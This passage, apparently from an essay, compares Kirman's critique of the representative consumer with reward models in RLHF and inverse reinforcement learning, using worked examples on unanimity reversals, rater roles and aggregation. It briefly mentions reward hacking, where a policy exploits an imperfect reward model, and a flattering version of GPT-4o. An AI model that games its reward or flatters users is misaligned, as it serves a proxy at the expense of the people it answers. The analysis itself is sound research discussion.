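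| Goods | Each person chooses a basket | Everyone gets the same default | Less likely, except for decisions that affect everyone |
| People | The consumers are the whole group | Raters are a sample of users, or outsiders | More likely with outsiders |
| Reaction | Tastes stay fixed | Users may change what they want or what they report | Unclear |

### Fit and data

In a market, the representative can be wrong for the group even when its purchases match the group's exactly, as Jerison's example of the doubled price shows. Jerison points out that letting the purchases differ could only make such errors larger.

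In reward models, imperfect fit causes most of the problem. If every rater picks X over Y, a model that reproduced this result would rank X above Y. Hollender and Kraiczy describe a linear model that scores three responses using two features. If the responses don't lie on a straight line when plotted by those features, the model can produce any gaps between their scores, so the best fit never reverses a unanimous preference. Adding a fourth response makes a reversal possible. Developers can therefore reduce reversals by building models that fit better, a remedy that economists don't have.

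Developers also start with better evidence, because they can see when all the raters chose X over Y, while an economist who has only total purchases can't list the choices on which everyone agreed. Jerison's Lemma 1 guarantees that at least one person agrees with the representative when its purchases directly reveal a preference, but many of its preferences are only inferred. A developer's fitted model may also contradict a choice that all the raters made, even on a pair in its training data, as sometimes happened in the study of group rankings. The developer can find such errors by checking the model's scores for every pair on which the raters agreed.

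The check covers only pairs that several people have judged, not new pairs. Halpern and colleagues note that a reward model has to generalise from rated responses to new ones, from the developers' prompts to users' prompts, and from a sample of raters to a wider population.

### From a score to behaviour

A mistaken reward model changes what the AI trained on it does, whereas a mistaken representative consumer does no harm until somebody acts on its preferences. In one of the earlier examples, every rater preferred response D to response A, but the fitted reward model scored A 0.47 higher. If the AI starts out equally likely to give either response, training with β = 5 makes it choose A over D 91% of the time. If it instead gave D ten times as often as A before training, the same training would leave the two about equally common.

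Training can also find responses that nobody thought to compare. The fitted weights in that example were 0.47 on the first feature and zero on the second, so a response with features (5, −10) scores 2.35 and A scores 0.94. But that response is worth −5 to every rater, while A is worth 3 to the majority and −2 to the minority, so everyone would much rather have A. Developers call this reward hacking, and *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes it as a permanent possibility whenever the reward model is imperfect. An economist who compares a handful of policies is less likely to find one that exploits the representative agent's errors this much.

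### Decisions that affect everyone

People in a market can agree that one set of prices is better even though they buy different things. Users of a default all get the same answer, so users with different tastes will rarely agree that another single answer would be better. This makes a reversal less likely and the loss from having one default (claim 2) more likely. Personalisation can recover some of that loss.

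Personalisation can't help when a single decision affects everyone. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) studies such decisions, including how to allocate kidneys and distribute donated food. Even a reward model that fits perfectly can produce a reversal in these cases.

Suppose an AI decides whether to run a late bus to each of a town's three equally large districts. A bus is worth 3 to the district it serves and costs each of the other two 1 in taxes. Residents compare "run" with "cancel" for one bus at a time and choose what is better for them. Two thirds choose to cancel each bus, and the reward model matches this exactly by scoring "cancel" 0.69 higher than "run". An AI that always picks the higher score cancels all three buses, which leaves every district with 0. If all three buses ran, every district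 would get 3 − 1 − 1 = 1.

The votes don't record how much each district cares, as in the election for sheriff, judge and fire chief. This example is very close to Kirman's case because the reward model fits every comparison perfectly, and its ranking differs from everyone's only on the choice between two whole timetables, which nobody compared.

If the AI instead matched the residents' votes, it would run each bus a third of the time, and each district would get a third of a point on average. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that training on pooled ratings can produce this result, which is the same on average as letting a randomly chosen person decide everything.

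Their alternative requires separate estimates of each person's preferences. Let θₙ be the weights that person n puts on the features of a decision, and let ψ be how much of each feature the AI's decisions deliver on average, compared with choosing at random. Person n's welfare is then θₙ · ψ. A planner can look for the ψ that maximizes a weighted sum of everyone's welfare, and can also limit the harm to any person or group. If everyone's welfare counts equally, the AI would run all three buses, because each adds 3 − 2 = 1 to the total.

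### Raters who are not users

In Kirman's argument, the consumers whose choices are aggregated are also the people whose welfare is in question. An AI system's raters are often only a sample of its users, or people who will never use it. If developers draw all their raters from among the users, the raters share any preference that all the users share. If the raters are outsiders, they may all prefer Y while every user prefers X. A reward model that reflects the raters' preferences perfectly will then rank Y above X, which is wrong for every user even though it matches every rater's preference. For example, raters who judge computer code without running it might all choose the answer with the most polished explanation, while the programmers who use the assistant want code that works.

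Whether the raters' agreement should settle the matter depends on why the developers asked them. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles:

- Extension: raters apply the designers' own view of what the AI should do.
- Evidence: raters provide independent evidence about some fact, which may be a moral or social one.
- Authority: raters represent the wider population and have some right to decide.

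Economists expect a ranking to respect unanimity because they treat people as the judges of their own welfare. Raters have a similar standing only in the third role, and only if they represent the users. If they are just applying a company's guidelines, their agreement shows that the guidelines are clear, but users may still dislike the result.

The raters' role also affects how developers should treat unreliable raters. If the ratings are evidence, removing these raters makes sense. If raters have authority, removing them takes away their vote, which can change many verdicts, as it did in the harm ratings that Ghafouri and colleagues studied.

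### People who react

The people in Kirman's diagram change what they buy when prices change, but their tastes stay the same. Users of an AI system, however, may come to like what it gives them. If every user would have preferred X before the launch, but half prefer Y after a year of getting it, whether researchers find a reversal could depend on when they ask.

People may also change what they report. One shopper among millions can't move prices by buying things they don't want, but a district that knows its answers will affect the bus timetable has a reason to exaggerate. Suppose the AI adds up reported utilities, and one district claims that it loses 10 from a neighbour's bus instead of 1. The total for that bus falls from 1 to −8, the AI cancels it, and the district that exaggerated avoids its real loss of 1. If every district does the same, the town loses all three buses and each district's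 utility returns to 0.

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that certain rules for voting on each decision separately give nobody a reason to lie. In this town, though, honest separate votes cancel every bus. Wojtowicz and colleagues call these rules "unanimous", meaning only that they choose the best outcome when everyone has identical preferences. The Pareto condition is stricter because it also applies when people have different preferences but all prefer one particular outcome to another.

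### Learning one reward from many people

Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring what people want from what they do. Researchers look for a reward that would explain the behaviour they observe, instead of asking raters to compare options. According to *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023), the idea dates from 1964 and has also been called structural estimation, the term economists use.

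The traditional methods assume that everyone in the data has the same reward. *Expressing Diverse Human Driving Behavior with Probabilistic Rewards and Online Inference* (2020) argues that this captures only average behaviour, and learns several rewards instead. *Inverse Reinforce Learning with Nonparametric Behavior Clustering* (2017) alternates between sorting examples of behaviour into groups and learning a reward for each group, until the groups stop changing. For language models, *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) learns different reward models for different users, then studies how to combine them when developers need a single model. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) learns from several people who all behave imperfectly, and works with a set of possible rewards.

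Google Maps is the nearest thing to a representative agent in everyday use. Google trained its model on a large sample of de-identified trips, and the model learned one reward for each region of the world. The reward gives every stretch of road a score, and the app recommends the route with the best total. About 50% of its routes exactly matched the ones drivers took, compared with 43% for a method that combined travel time with hand-set penalties. In Nottingham, the map data wrongly marked a road as private because it had a gate, although the gate is never closed. The model learned from drivers' behaviour to send people through.

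The regional rewards worked less well outside their own regions, which suggests that drivers' preferences, or at least their habits, differ from place to place. The paper leaves differences between individual drivers to future work. It also acknowledges that many different rewards can explain the same trips. For example, doubling every penalty would leave the best route unchanged, so a reward can predict routes well and still misstate how strong drivers' preferences are.

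This does not make Google Maps a case of Kirman's paradox. The app uses the reward to suggest a route to one driver, who can ignore the suggestion, and it learned the reward from drivers who faced similar choices. The risk would be greater if a city used the same reward to decide which roads to build or close, because no driver in the data made that kind of choice.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Individual-Level Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games*, show that an earlier method of inferring rewards from a crowd's behavior works only if people cooperate fully. The method treats the crowd as if one controller were moving everybody to get the highest average reward. If people don't cooperate fully, the reward it infers is likely to be wrong.

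Braess's road network shows how wrong it can be to assume that a single controller chooses everyone's route. All 4,000 drivers take the shortcut, and their trips last 80 minutes. A controller who cared only about average time would send just 500 of them that way, so someone who assumes a controller might conclude that drivers hate the wide roads. The dislike would have to be equivalent to at least 35 minutes a trip, so that 45 minutes on a wide road feels like 80. On that assumption, the old 65-minute trip felt like 100 minutes and the shortcut has saved everyone 20, when it has actually made every trip 15 minutes longer.

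A planner who trusted this method would keep the shortcut open even though every driver would be better off without it. All the drivers in this example are identical, so the unanimity reversal doesn't come from differences between them. Kirman's case requires such differences. Jerison notes that a representative consumer can accurately judge the welfare of consumers who are all identical.

Chen and colleagues avoid the mistake by inferring what each individual wants, given what the rest of the crowd is doing. In simulations where people weren't fully cooperative, their method recovered the true rewards better and performed better when conditions changed. Cao, Dayanıklı and Shi (2026), in *Inverse Learning of the Altruism and Cost Level*, allow for crowds that are partly selfish and partly cooperative, and estimate the degree of altruism from noisy observations. They hope such methods will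 help policymakers design incentives, which would bring this research close to the kind of economics Kirman criticised.

### How Kirman's exact case could return

Suppose a company gives subscribers to its AI service monthly credits to spend on images and text. It has tried many combinations of prices and credit allowances and recorded the total use each time. It deletes the records of individual subscribers to protect their privacy. An AI agent that manages the prices then fits a model of one imaginary subscriber to the totals, and the fit is perfect.

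Half of the subscribers have the tastes of the first person in Jerison's doubled-price example, and the other half have the tastes of the second. The agent considers doubling the price of an image and raising everyone's allowance by 50%. The imaginary subscriber needs only 12% more credits to make up for the higher price, so the agent goes ahead. Every real subscriber needs 75% more, so the 50% raise leaves them all worse off.

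The company could have avoided this by keeping individual records, since each subscriber's own choices would have revealed the 75%. It could also have let people choose between the old plan and the new one. Even without doing either, it could have seen from the totals that the new allowance wouldn't cover the average subscriber's old usage, so Lemma 1 doesn't guarantee that anyone gains.

Such a large error is unlikely in practice. Jerison shows that it requires a Giffen good. Giffen goods are usually staple foods that poor households depend on, and few people depend on AI-generated text in that way.

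A milder error doesn't require a Giffen good. Sandomirskiy and Ushchev (2024), in *The geometry of consumer preference aggregation*, study people who would buy twice as much of everything if their income doubled. In one of their examples, a group spends a third of its money on good 1 and the rest on good 2, whatever the prices. The price of good 1 then rises from 1 to 32 and the price of good 2 falls from 64 to 32. Two very different groups of three people, each with an income of 1, fit this description:

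| | Effect on each person, as a change in income at the old prices | Total |
|---|---|---|
| All three spend a third on good 1 | −0.50 for everyone | −1.50 |
| One buys only good 1 and two buy only good 2 | −0.97 for the first, +1 for each of the others | +1.03 |

(Sandomirskiy and Ushchev print the second total as 63/32, or 1.97, but their formula gives 33/32.) Both groups buy the same total at every price, so they have the same representative, whose calculated loss is 1.50. That figure is correct for the first group, but the second group gains. Sandomirskiy and Ushchev prove that, on this measure, the representative's figure is always the lowest that the group's purchases allow.

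The person who buys only good 1 agrees with the representative, so this isn't a unanimity reversal. A reversal can't happen here if everyone's share of total income is fixed. The logarithm of the representative's cost of living is the income-weighted average of the logarithms of everyone's cost of living, so if the cost of living falls for everyone, it must fall for the representative too. A company whose subscribers behaved like this could still reject a price change that would bring most of them large gains, and it couldn't detect the mistake from its usage totals.

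### Is the analogy misleading?

The best reason to drop the comparison with Kirman is that it can lead people to the wrong remedy. A better fit cannot help an economist whose representative agent already predicts every purchase, but a developer may be able to remove most reversals with a more flexible model or more varied comparisons. Someone who blamed averaging for the flattering version of GPT-4o might recommend a separate model for each user, which could have made the flattery worse. The comparison also draws attention to unanimous groups, which are rare among millions of users, and away from ordinary disagreement. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* treats the inability of one reward to represent a diverse society as a limit on AI alignment in general, which changing the training method would not remove.

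Kirman's main point, however, does not depend on purchases or prices. The reward model in the bus example predicts every choice perfectly but is still a poor guide to what is good for the residents. The representative that gives the same answer for two groups with opposite interests has the same fault. Both lack information about who chose what and how much they cared, which developers also discard when they pool ratings.

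The first argument is more convincing for an assistant that answers one person at a time. Users can compare the answers directly, and developers can test whether the reward model's scores match the users' judgments. The second is more convincing for a system that sets prices, plans roads or divides a shared budget. The people affected can choose only within the arrangement the system sets, so their behaviour may never show that they would all prefer a different one.
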